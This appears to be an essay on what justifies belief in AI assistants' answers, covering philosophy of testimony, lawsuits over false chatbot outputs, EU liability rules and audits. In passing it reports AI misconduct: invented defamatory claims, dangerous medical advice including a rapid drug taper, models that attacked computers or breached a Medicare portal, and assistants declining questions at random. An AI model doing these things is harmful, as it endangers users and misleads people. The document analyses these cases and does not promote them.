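Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* (2025) that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can hold it answerable through sanctions. A model's outputs lack that function after pre-training alone. Further training for correctness may supply it, but users still cannot sanction the model. They can think less of it and complain, but Butlin and Viebahn deny that this is bad for the model, because it has no interests. *Chatting with Bots* takes a middle position and classes chatbots as "proto-assertors", whose outputs fall short of full assertion. That may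 well describe them better, but a proto-assertor still could not make amends to someone its answers had harmed.

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp think that an artefact can have obligations that come from its function. A smoke alarm ought to sound when there is smoke, and it fails in that obligation if it stays silent, though nobody would expect it to apologise. An assistant whose function is to inform people would likewise have an obligation to give true answers, which would explain the thought that it should have got the medicines right. But it is unclear what an assistant's function is, since developers also train assistants to please their users. And if the function is to give true answers, a firm disposition to fulfil it looks much like reliability, so the woman would again have to ask about the track record.

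Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and argues that a chatbot's words have no literal meaning, since there are no intentions behind them and the chatbot doesn't follow linguistic conventions. On this view, users make believe that a character is talking to them, and the text is a prop, like a banana that an actor uses as Brutus's dagger. The banana works as a dagger in the play whatever the farmer grew it for. Users need not be deluded. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could type to it in private. Mallory suggests that she was no more confused than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

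People can still learn about the real world from such a game. Someone who uses a pocket calculator treats the marks on its screen as an answer, and can believe it because the outputs reliably match arithmetic. Mallory thinks that chatbots can provide knowledge in much the same way, through "quasi-testimony", and that how far to trust one depends on its design and training data. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, similarly recommends reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. The comparison can help with questions about competence, but it fails when a user wants someone to answer for an error.

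Lackey described a creationist who teaches evolution without believing it. She argued that pupils can gain knowledge from this teacher, who lacks it herself, because what matters is whether her statements are reliable, not whether she believes them. Pritchard considers the teacher untrustworthy. Her statements are reliable largely because her job requires her to teach what biologists have established, and a school can check that she does. The pupils therefore depend less on her convictions than on the people who hold her to the syllabus. An assistant's users may depend on its developer in the same way.

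### Whether the developer speaks through the assistant

Several philosophers have proposed that a company speaks through its chatbot much as it speaks through a press officer. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes Philip Nickel's 2013 claim that the ultimate responsibility for artificial speech lies with persons or companies, or with nobody. Green and Michel hold that such systems perform "proxy speech acts" on behalf of the engineers who designed them. Butlin and Viebahn also allow that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy. A column in *Communications of the ACM* raises the possibility that the real testifier is the collective of people whose writing the model learned from. Agreement among those people might be evidence for an answer, but it can't be an assurance, because none of them undertook to answer a user's question.

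Löhr accepts the proxy account for simple assistants. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But he thinks the account fails for a more sophisticated system that keeps learning after it is sold. He imagines a future Alexa whose manual warns that it may need a year to adapt to its owner. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault. Löhr argues that the company could not have foreseen or prevented the mistake, so the owner has no good reason to resent the company, and there is no other person to blame. He calls this a "speech act responsibility gap". He would rather broaden the notion of responsibility to cover chatbots than conclude that they don't really speak.

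Much of this depends on what kind of machine we imagine. The model behind an ordinary assistant keeps the same parameters from one conversation to the next, and the developer decides when to change them. The developer can't foresee every answer, but people hold a drug company responsible for a batch of tablets even though it can't foresee which one will be defective. Löhr himself says that Amazon would be liable for a defective product if Alexa's errors continued after it was supposed to have learned.

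"Vouching" may therefore describe what a developer does better than "speaking through". Sparrow and Flenady (2025) use this description in *The Testimony Gap*, following the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to claim something is to commit oneself to defending it with reasons. Machines can't be responsible for anything, so they can't make claims in this sense. Sparrow and Flenady infer that a machine's output justifies belief only if some person accepts responsibility for it. They think people rarely notice this because somebody, such as a designer or manufacturer, has nearly always vouched for the machine already.

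A good record could justify belief in an AI assistant's answers even if nobody vouches for them. Brandom discusses a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. He allows that a person who knows this may conclude from a squawk that something red is nearby, although the parrot has claimed nothing and nobody has vouched for it. Someone who vouches for an assistant has to defend its record when others dispute it, and can't avoid responsibility by replying that the machine said so. That person doesn't need to understand how the machine works. Sparrow and Flenady think it may be enough that someone with a history of sound judgement has observed it over time and found it reliable. They also warn that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for outputs that they never vouched for and had no means of checking.

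Vouching works for answers that the developer never foresaw. No engineer has read the sentence about the woman's medicines, but the developer can test thousands of similar answers and take responsibility for the error rate. But that commitment is to users in general. If the developer commits to 99% of these answers being right and hers is in the other 1%, it has kept its commitment even though her answer is false. To be answerable to her, it would have to promise something about each answer, such as to investigate any error and pay for the harm. Löhr is right that people expect a speaker to be answerable to the listener, since someone who tells a friend something false owes that friend an explanation.

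Deciding who should vouch for an answer is harder when another business stands between the developer and the user. Suppose the woman asks her question on a pharmacy chain's website, where the assistant runs on an AI company's model. The pharmacy wrote the hidden instructions, chose the leaflets that the assistant searches and put its name at the top of the page. The AI company trained the model and can update it. If the answer is false because the pharmacy uploaded an old leaflet, the AI company could hardly have prevented the error. The error might instead come from an update that made the model less accurate about doses, and the pharmacy may not know the update happened.

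Green and Michel's proposal would assign both errors to the engineers who designed the system, which seems wrong for the leaflet error. It also leaves out what the woman could see. In Hinchman's terms, the pharmacy invited her trust, so it should answer to her. If the fault was in the model, the pharmacy can try to recover the cost from the AI company. But the pharmacy's name gives her a reason to believe the answer only if the pharmacy has examined what it is vouching for, by testing the whole assistant and repeating the tests after updates.

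### Compensation and care

If the developer promises to pay for any harm that a false answer causes, the user has a remedy, but the promise doesn't make the answer any more likely to be true. Luggage insurance similarly compensates a traveller for a lost suitcase without making the suitcase more likely to arrive.

A developer's promise to pay for its system's errors may also be evidence that it took care beforehand. It will lose money if the system makes many errors, so its willingness to promise suggests that it expects few. The promise also gives it a reason to keep errors few. The promise bears on whether a user should believe an answer only as evidence of this care.

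A developer's willingness to pay for its assistant's errors is fairly weak evidence that the assistant is reliable, because a very profitable company might pay every claim and change nothing. Suppose half of all developers are careful and their assistants get 1% of drug questions wrong, while the other half are careless and their assistants get 2% wrong. A user who knows nothing else about a developer should expect an error rate of 1.5%. If she learns that it pays for its errors, and this makes her 90% sure that it is careful, the expected rate falls to 1.1%. She would learn more from a published test of the assistant. Accountability is most useful where there are no test results, as when the developer releases a new version, because a developer that will have to pay for new errors has a reason to look for them before the release.

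### When an improvement pays

That reason is stronger when the developer has to pay for more of the harm. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers, 2% of them are wrong, and each error does 100 dollars' worth of harm on average. Halving the error rate would prevent 10,000 errors and a million dollars' worth of harm. If the improvement costs 200,000 dollars, it is well worth making for society as a whole.

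The developer, however, saves only the share of the harm that it would have had to pay for. Call this share s. If the assistant gives N answers, the error rate falls from e₀ to e₁, each error does harm h and the improvement costs c, the improvement pays for itself when

s × N × (e₀ − e₁) × h > c

In the example, the developer gains only if s × 1,000,000 is more than 200,000, which means it must pay for more than 20% of the harm. At 10% it would lose 100,000 dollars by improving the assistant, and at 50% it would gain 300,000. Halving the error rate again, from 1% to 0.5%, would prevent only 5,000 errors, so at the same cost the developer would gain only if it paid for more than 40% of the harm.

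The developer's share of the cost of harm can be small even if it has promised to pay in full. If users notice half of the harm, can trace half of what they notice to the assistant, and recover 60% of what they trace, the developer pays for 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15% of it. The improvement would then lose money. If users noticed 70% of the harm, the share would rise to 21% and the improvement would just cover its cost. A company with no legal duty to compensate its users may still bear some of the cost if damage to its reputation drives customers away.

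A developer might also reduce what it pays more cheaply by having the assistant decline more questions. If the assistant declined half of all questions at random, the number of errors would fall from 20,000 to 10,000, as with the improvement. But 2% of the answers it gave would still be wrong, so a user who got an answer would have no more reason to believe it. This is close to the over-caution that Hawley describes. Declining makes the remaining answers more believable only if the assistant declines the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

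### Four conditions

A developer's accountability gives users a reason to believe its assistant's answers only if four things are true:

- Attribution: people can establish which system produced an answer and which company answers for it.
- Control: that company is able to make such errors rarer.
- Detection: enough of the errors come to light.
- Sanction: errors cost the company more than it would have spent on preventing them.

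To attribute a false answer to a developer, someone must have kept a record of the conversation and the assistant's version; a company name on the screen is not enough. The user may not be able to reproduce the answer by asking again, because assistants sample their answers and developers update the assistants. A company that has no control over the assistant can only pay for its errors, so the payments are not evidence of how careful the company is.

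Companies are much easier to sanction than models. Butlin and Viebahn objected that nothing can be bad for a model, but a company can lose money and customers. How much it could lose depends partly on courts and statutes.

Detection is probably the weakest point in the woman's case. If the combination harms her slowly, she may blame her illness or age and never complain. A company that pays only for the errors people notice has more reason to prevent an invented court decision, which a judge will discover, than a bad answer about two tablets. Pharmacists who regularly checked a sample of the assistant's answers could find errors that patients miss, but the checks would give her a reason to believe the answer only if she knew about them.

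## What developers can be held to in practice

Suppose the woman takes both tablets because the assistant told her they were safe together, and a week later she is in hospital with internal bleeding. She would want to know who has to compensate her and what she would have to prove. The answer also matters to other users, because a developer's accountability gives them a reason to believe its assistant only if someone can enforce it.

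### A company that answers for its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the clearest win for a user so far. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, but Air Canada refused him the reduction because its policy didn't cover trips already taken. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page that stated the policy correctly.

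The tribunal treated this as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that five things were more likely than not:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada denied that it was liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, called this argument "remarkable", and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

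This case easily met most of the four conditions for accountability. The chatbot was on the airline's own site, the airline could correct it, and the error became apparent as soon as Moffatt asked for the money. But the sanction was small. If only one misled customer in twenty took a claim to a tribunal, the airline would pay for about 5% of the losses, which is too little to make most improvements worth their cost.

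The decision would help the woman sue a pharmacy chain if she had used an assistant on its website, but it would help her less against the company that made the model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and no AI developer took part in the case. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that an English court would reason similarly, but lists several open questions, including who is responsible when a business gets its AI from another company and how often the business should test the answers.

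She would also have more to prove than Moffatt, whose refused refund showed that the chatbot's answer was wrong and how much money it had cost. She would need medical evidence that the combination had caused the bleeding. The pharmacy might point to a disclaimer as well. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether they would have protected it.

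### Warnings, and the people an answer is about

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in Georgia in 2025 partly because it showed that it had warned its users. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) recounts how the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. ChatGPT had made up the accusation, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

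Walters lost for several independent reasons. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025), the judge held that no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, given the warnings and the other evidence. Walters was also a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning under American law that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) adds that he failed to show that the journalist had believed the output. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, reports that he could not prove even negligence, or recover damages.

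A warning that protects a developer in this way also removes a reason to believe its assistant. If no reasonable person would take ChatGPT's answers as fact, a reasonable patient shouldn't take "safe at normal doses" as fact either, and OpenAI could hardly claim to have vouched for the answer. But the judge was considering a reader in Riehl's position, a journalist who had already seen the system fail several times. Another court could find that a patient who asked one question and got one clear answer relied on it reasonably, despite a small-print warning.

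Walters, however, was the subject of the answer, not the user. Defamation law protects people in that position, and some of them have had more success in Germany. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that in May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to fraud, though none of the cited pages did. Google argued that users could check those pages, but the court replied that the summary read as a complete statement in its own right.

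In September, a court in Aachen followed the Munich court in the case of a doctor who had left his post at a hospital. When people searched for the reason, Google's AI Mode gave them details of criminal proceedings against a different man. The doctor had explained the mistake to Google in late August, and Google had replied that it would take no action. The court ordered Google to stop, with fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation, and said Google could have found the error by comparing the answer with its sources. The court did not hear from Google before making the order, and Google can still challenge it.

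In June, a Berlin court had taken the opposite view, treating AI Overviews as a new kind of search result rather than as statements by Google. The summary in that case, a trademark dispute, had accurately repeated what other websites said, so both outcomes could be right even though the courts' reasoning conflicts. No higher court has resolved the conflict, because Google settled the Munich case during its appeal. If companies keep settling, they can treat false answers as a routine expense, and what the law requires of them will remain unclear.

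American courts are at an earlier stage. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge let Robby Starbuck continue his case against Google, whose former chatbot, Bard, falsely accused him of sexual assault. She left the new questions about AI for later, including whether Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model. Starbuck claims it did and says he learned this from the chatbot. The judge wouldn't dismiss the claim before the parties had exchanged evidence, but the chatbot's statements are weak evidence because language models often misidentify what drives their own choices.

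These rulings help the woman only indirectly. They give companies a reason to prevent false statements about people, who will often find out and have a reputation to defend. The words "safe together" damage nobody's reputation, so if they are false, the patient is probably the only person who will complain.

### Users who say an answer harmed them

Several users or their families have sued OpenAI over medical advice, but as of December 2026 none of the cases described here has led to a ruling on whether the company is liable.

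One of them begins almost exactly like the woman's. David Rosenthal asked ChatGPT whether he could take hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, after 30 milligrams of the stimulant Adderall. He alleges that it told him there were "no dangerous interactions", according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He claims that ChatGPT's constant encouragement, including its support when he decided to stop taking a mood stabiliser, worsened his mental illness until a hospital admitted him against his will. The harm he describes didn't come from the two drugs interacting, and he accepts that ChatGPT sometimes told him to follow his doctor's orders. A court would have to separate the effect of the conversations from that of an illness he already had, which is much harder than deciding whether one sentence was false.

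The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reports another case, in which Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died of respiratory failure after mixing drugs and alcohol. His mother testified to the US Congress that ChatGPT had assured him the combination was safe.

The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October 2026. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports their allegation that GPT-4o wrote her a schedule for stopping her anti-seizure drug, going from 400 milligrams a day to nothing in about 25 days. She died about two days after her last dose. The *New York Times* reviewed her chat history and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the model was no longer available and that ChatGPT was not a substitute for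 medical care.

Wan's chat history makes it unusually easy to establish what answers the system gave her, but such evidence will often be missing. CBS News quotes researchers at Binghamton University who complain that when AI advice causes harm, there is no record outside the platform and no channel for users to report it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the cases that reach court are most of the serious ones or a tiny fraction of them.

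The families accuse OpenAI of negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence. The design claim may matter most for future users because it concerns how the system behaves in general, whereas negligence requires proof that the company was careless. But the design claim can succeed only if ChatGPT is a product, which OpenAI denies. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that the company made this argument in Florida, where it faces lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at a university. Those suits concern a criminal's use of information from ChatGPT, so even a clear ruling might not settle the case of a patient who followed false advice.

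American developers may also try to rely on Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Search Engine Journal notes that no American court has squarely decided whether the law covers text that a model writes. A broad reading would make most of these arguments about negligence and design irrelevant.

### Europe's new product rules

A patient in the European Union may have an easier route, because *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if no one was careless. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product even if it runs on the company's own computers. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. Assistants already on sale by then fall under the older law, and courts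 may have to decide when an update amounts to a new product.

The woman would have to prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. One false answer might not be enough, since nobody is entitled to expect an assistant that never makes a mistake. She would have a stronger case if she could show that the assistant often called dangerous drug pairs safe, or that it answered from memory when it could easily have consulted a drug database.

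She could not easily find this out on her own, and the directive has two rules to help her. Under Article 9, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. This might include its record of the conversation, the version she used and the results of its tests on drug questions. Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if

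- the developer fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm.

In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient has shown that it is likely and proving it remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Together, the presumptions prevent a developer from winning simply because its system is too opaque for a patient to explain.

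Warnings also count for much less under the directive than they did in Georgia. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The manufacturer also cannot exclude this liability in its terms of use. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer would find that hard to argue about false answers in general, because they are a well-known problem, but it might be able to argue it about an unusual kind of failure.

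According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm, even though some philosophers worry that nobody is responsible when a learning machine does something its maker could not have foreseen. In the pharmacy example, the pharmacy could be liable as the manufacturer of the assistant and the AI company as the manufacturer of a component. If the pharmacy had instead built its assistant on a free model that volunteers had released non-commercially, only the pharmacy would be liable.

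The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, and damage to private property or data. It excludes pure economic loss, which means losing money without any such injury or damage. It would therefore not cover Moffatt's extra fare or the fine that the two American lawyers paid for citing invented cases.

The losses that the directive excludes can be serious. Proto Thema's *ChatGPT* reports that Klaus Elmfelt, a 60-year-old Dane, alleges that ChatGPT told him he could legally stop paying his rent and that his landlord couldn't evict him. He lost his home in June 2026 and is suing OpenAI in San Francisco, where no court has yet tested his account. A European who proved the same facts would still struggle to claim for an eviction under the directive, and would probably have to rely on national contract or negligence law, under which carelessness may matter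 again.

### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

All of this assumes that the directive applies to answers, which is uncertain. The same recital that makes software a product says that information is not a product, and that the rules should therefore not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A developer could say that its software worked properly and that the woman's complaint is about information.

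A developer sued over a harmful answer could cite the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had published a column on the medical uses of horseradish that told readers to leave it on their skin for hours, and a reader who did so was injured. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. 2TG's barristers' note *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021) explains that a defect has to lie in characteristics inherent to the product itself. The advice was a service, and the newspaper was only its medium. The court was applying the older product liability directive, which did not mention software, but the new directive's recital on information supports the same conclusion.

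An assistant's answer is like the column in that the harm comes from a reader believing the words and acting on them. If that similarity were decisive, no false answer could make an assistant defective.

But printing the newspaper on better paper would not have prevented the injury, whereas an assistant's software generates the answer as it runs. If an assistant regularly calls dangerous pairs of drugs safe, engineers may be able to fix this by changing the software, so the tendency looks like a characteristic of the product. According to the recital, software can cause damage "through its execution", and the recital's examples of mere information, such as media files and e-books, have content that somebody fixed in advance. The rule on unexpected behaviour would also lose much of its point for chat assistants if everything they wrote were exempt.

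The argument is weaker when the assistant passes on somebody else's mistake. Three versions of the woman's case show why:

1. The assistant searches nothing and composes a false answer.
2. It finds a correct leaflet but leaves out the word "not".
3. It finds an incorrect leaflet and reports it faithfully.

In the first two cases, the fault lies in how the software works. The third is close to the horseradish case, because the false advice was already in the leaflet and the assistant passed it on. A patient who argues that a safe assistant would have chosen a better source is complaining about how the assistant selects documents, and she would need evidence that it does this badly.

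The better reading is therefore that an assistant can be defective because it tends to produce dangerous answers, even though no single answer is a product. No court has yet decided this under the new directive, so users cannot count on compensation, though developers in Europe have reason to take the risk of liability seriously.

### What regulators can do

Regulators can act before a person harmed by an AI system's answer discovers the cause. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chat assistants. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model, require changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

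These sums could easily exceed the cost of an improvement, but the duties behind them are only loosely related to the woman's question. Developers must document their models, respect copyright and give information to businesses that build on them. The makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale threats to public health or safety. None of these duties sets an acceptable error rate for questions about medicines. A user who received a false answer could report it to the authorities, but she could not use the Commission's powers to obtain compensation.

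American states have started to act through their attorneys general, the officials who bring cases on a state's behalf. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026. They filed separately, but their complaints share long identical passages and list the same outside lawyers.

California followed in November with a suit in which its attorney general accuses OpenAI of inadequate safety procedures and of misleading consumers and the public in its statements, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. OpenAI says that it has been open about the problems and that the suit singles it out for something that affects every major AI laboratory. The case is mainly about experimental models that attacked another company's computers, so it has little to do with false answers. But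 the accusation of misleading the public could matter to users of assistants, because it offers a way to hold a developer to what it has chosen to say about its own product.

### What developers say about themselves

Developers make several kinds of statement about their assistants, and some of them conflict. They typically disclaim the accuracy of the answers in their terms of use. These terms are a contract, but they mainly protect the company, which can cite them to argue that a user should not have relied on the answers. OpenAI stresses that even ChatGPT Health, its separate space for medical questions launched in January 2026, is no substitute for professional care.

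OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec is a set of rules for its models, and Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. A user whose assistant departs from one of these documents has no obvious right to compensation for that alone, and the company can rewrite the document.

Wan's parents use the Model Spec in a different way, to argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and could have applied one to prescription drugs. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that the document makes the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule, which users cannot override, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. If a court accepts the parents' argument, the document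 will have helped to establish control, one of the four conditions, even though it is not a promise to anyone.

Writing a rule that users cannot override doesn't ensure that the model will always obey it. Compliance with some rules is also harder to check, since it is easier to recognise a long passage from a novel than to say where general information about a drug becomes advice. A developer whose published rules are quoted against it may publish less next time, which would leave users with less information about the system.

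System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, come closest to what the woman needs because they contain test results. But the developer usually chooses which tests to run and report, so a card may contain nothing about drug interactions. An attorney general might treat knowingly false results as consumer deception, but would have much less to enforce if the company left out an unflattering test that no law required.

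Anthropic's safety policy included a pledge to pause the development of its models if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed the pledge in February 2026. The pledge was about catastrophic dangers and would not have made an answer about tablets more accurate, but its removal shows that a developer can withdraw a promise that only it controls. On Hawley's account of trustworthiness, a company that drops a commitment before it falls due has not left it unfulfilled, though it has given people less to rely on.

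A promise can have political backing and still be unenforceable. In September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a user could not sue a company for ignoring it. The companies might still keep to it to avoid public embarrassment or stricter laws.

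The main instruments meet the four conditions to very different degrees.

| Instrument | Attribution | Control | Detection | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim against the business that runs a chatbot | Good if the user keeps a record | Good over its own site, poor over the model | Left to the user | Often small |
| Product claim in an American court | Good if the chat history survives | Good | Left to the user or her family | Possibly large, but untested |
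| EU product liability directive | Helped by court-ordered disclosure | Good, since developers can update their software | Left to the user | Compensation for injury, but not for pure economic loss |
| European Commission's powers over models | Good | Good | The Commission can demand documents and run tests | Large fines, but no standard for accuracy |
| Developers' own undertakings | Good | Good | Mostly left to the developer | Weak, unless a statement is misleading |

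### Who else may look

The first three instruments in the table work only if a user realises that an answer has harmed her. Outside auditors could find errors that no patient has noticed, if they look for them.

Many audits examine a company's procedures rather than its assistant's answers. An auditor may check whether the company has a safety policy, whether its staff follow it and whether its board receives the right reports. A company could meet every requirement even if its assistant was wrong about one in five dangerous pairs of drugs. To help users who ask about drugs, auditors would have to test the whole assistant on drug questions. They would also learn a great deal from a sample of real conversations, but they would need to protect users' privacy.

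An Illinois law, SB 315, requires audits, but they do not begin until 2028, so a user in December 2026 has none to consult. Once they begin, their value to users will depend on what the auditors must measure and how much of it the public may read.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a developer's offices or systems, can in principle see more than a visiting auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed in September 2026 to admitting them. They might examine a model before its release and follow up a suspicious result with the engineers who built it. But their access depends on the company's consent unless a law guarantees it. If the company can also veto what they publish, readers can't tell whether their silence means they found nothing. If evaluators can publish without permission, subject to narrow limits for security and privacy, the public has a reason for confidence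 even when they report little.

OpenAI's late notice of a breach of a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, shows what can go wrong when the public depends on the developer to disclose a problem. An AI agent carried out the breach, so it isn't evidence of how often ChatGPT gives users false answers. If anything, a false answer is easier to overlook, because a breach leaves traces on somebody else's computers, where the owner may find them, while the only record of what an assistant told a patient about her tablets may be in her account and on the developer's servers.

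## Whether the three grounds survive without a stable interior

A sceptic can accept that track records, coherent commitments and accountable developers often justify belief, and still deny that any of them helps the woman with the two medicines. The argument runs as follows:

1. A ground supports an assistant's next answer only if something carries over to it from earlier cases.
2. What carries over must be a fixed mechanism, a set of commitments or a party in control of the answer.
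3. In current assistants the answer shifts with the context, the persona, the sampling and the version, so none of these carries over.
4. Therefore no ground supports the next answer.

If this is right, an assistant's record of answering 99% of drug questions correctly gives her no more reason to believe its next answer than a gambler's winning streak gives him to expect another win.

### What has to stay fixed

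Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, are not sceptics, but they agree that something in the model has to carry over from one case to the next. In their example, a doctor consults a model about a puzzling patient. She can't tell from its 95% score on a diagnostic benchmark whether to believe it now, because the model may have relied on shortcuts that fail for this patient. She could ask how it did on similar patients, but which patients are similar depends on the disease, which she is trying to identify. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she needs to know about whatever persists inside the model.

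Something must carry over from past cases to new ones, or a good record is only luck. But it need not be a commitment, or a mechanism that settles each result in advance. A thermometer can be reliable without having commitments. Radioactive decay is a more extreme case, because nobody can predict when a particular carbon-14 atom will decay, yet about half of any large sample decays in 5,700 years. The rate is dependable because every atom has the same chance of decaying in a given year.

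An assistant's success rate can also be steady while its individual answers vary. But questions differ from one another much more than carbon atoms do, so the rate holds only while the mix of questions, the conditions and the assistant's version stay the same.

A study of painkillers shows how much the mix matters. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, put 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen to eight models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra approved 38 of the 74 doses that the study's rules permitted and 17 of the 114 that they prohibited. Leaving aside questions with missing information, about 31% of its approvals were therefore wrong. But if only one question in ten had concerned a prohibited dose, the same behaviour would have made about 3% of its approvals wrong. (The rules follow the product labels, which can be stricter than general medical limits, so not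 every wrong approval would have hurt somebody.)

Conditions include the wording, the length of the conversation, the hidden instructions and the tools. The model version can be hard to identify. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) used one prompt and a temperature of zero throughout a two-week study, but could not confirm that OpenAI had left the model unchanged.

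A success rate is also fragile when nobody knows what produces it. Queloz and Beckmann describe a small model that classified film reviews reliably, partly by relying on actors' names. When researchers replaced a name with one that usually appeared in reviews of the opposite kind, the model often changed its classification. Its past accuracy would therefore have been a poor guide to how it would classify reviews of a popular actor's first bad film.

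The doctor's difficulty is therefore real, but it is less serious for the woman because she can name both drugs. A tester can then tell whether the pair is common or rare without knowing whether it is safe. If the assistant has a stable success rate on such pairs, that rate supports its answer even if the assistant has no commitments.

### Many mechanisms instead of one

A competent system may not have a single fixed mechanism for a task. Queloz and Beckmann describe an arrangement they call polyphony, comparing a language model to a jury whose members are replaced every morning and leave notes for their successors. No juror understands the whole case, and if some were absent, others would do their work. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 and another computes that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. Other researchers searched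 GPT-2, an early language model, twenty times for a small part of the network that could do a certain task alone, and found several that had little in common.

Queloz and Beckmann therefore look for "sound circuitry", meaning any combination of mechanisms that reflects the structure of the subject well enough to give correct answers. The model has to contain such a combination, the question has to activate it in the right way, and it has to control the output. Different combinations can meet these conditions on different occasions, so a model can be dependably competent without using the same mechanism every time.

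This makes inspection less conclusive, though. In an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku read a pregnant patient's symptoms and suggested asking about visual disturbances. The researchers found that an internal feature for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition, had contributed to the suggestion. When they suppressed the feature, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, a question that fits a rival diagnosis. This is good evidence that the model used the diagnosis in that case. But the same feature might not activate for the next patient, and the model's answer might still be sound without it.

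The lack of a stable interior weakens coherence more than the other two grounds, because coherence requires commitments that persist. In a polyphonic system, the ability to explain something and the ability to do it may depend on different mechanisms. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then wrote a poem in which "soft" was supposed to rhyme with "out" and, when asked, correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. Likewise, an assistant may explain well to the woman how her drugs interact and then fail to apply that explanation to her question.

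Even consistent answers would not be enough to justify trust. In Kousar and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent of the eight models, with 93.6% of its runs matching its most common answer to the question, but that answer was right only 54.8% of the time.

### Insuring what nobody can explain

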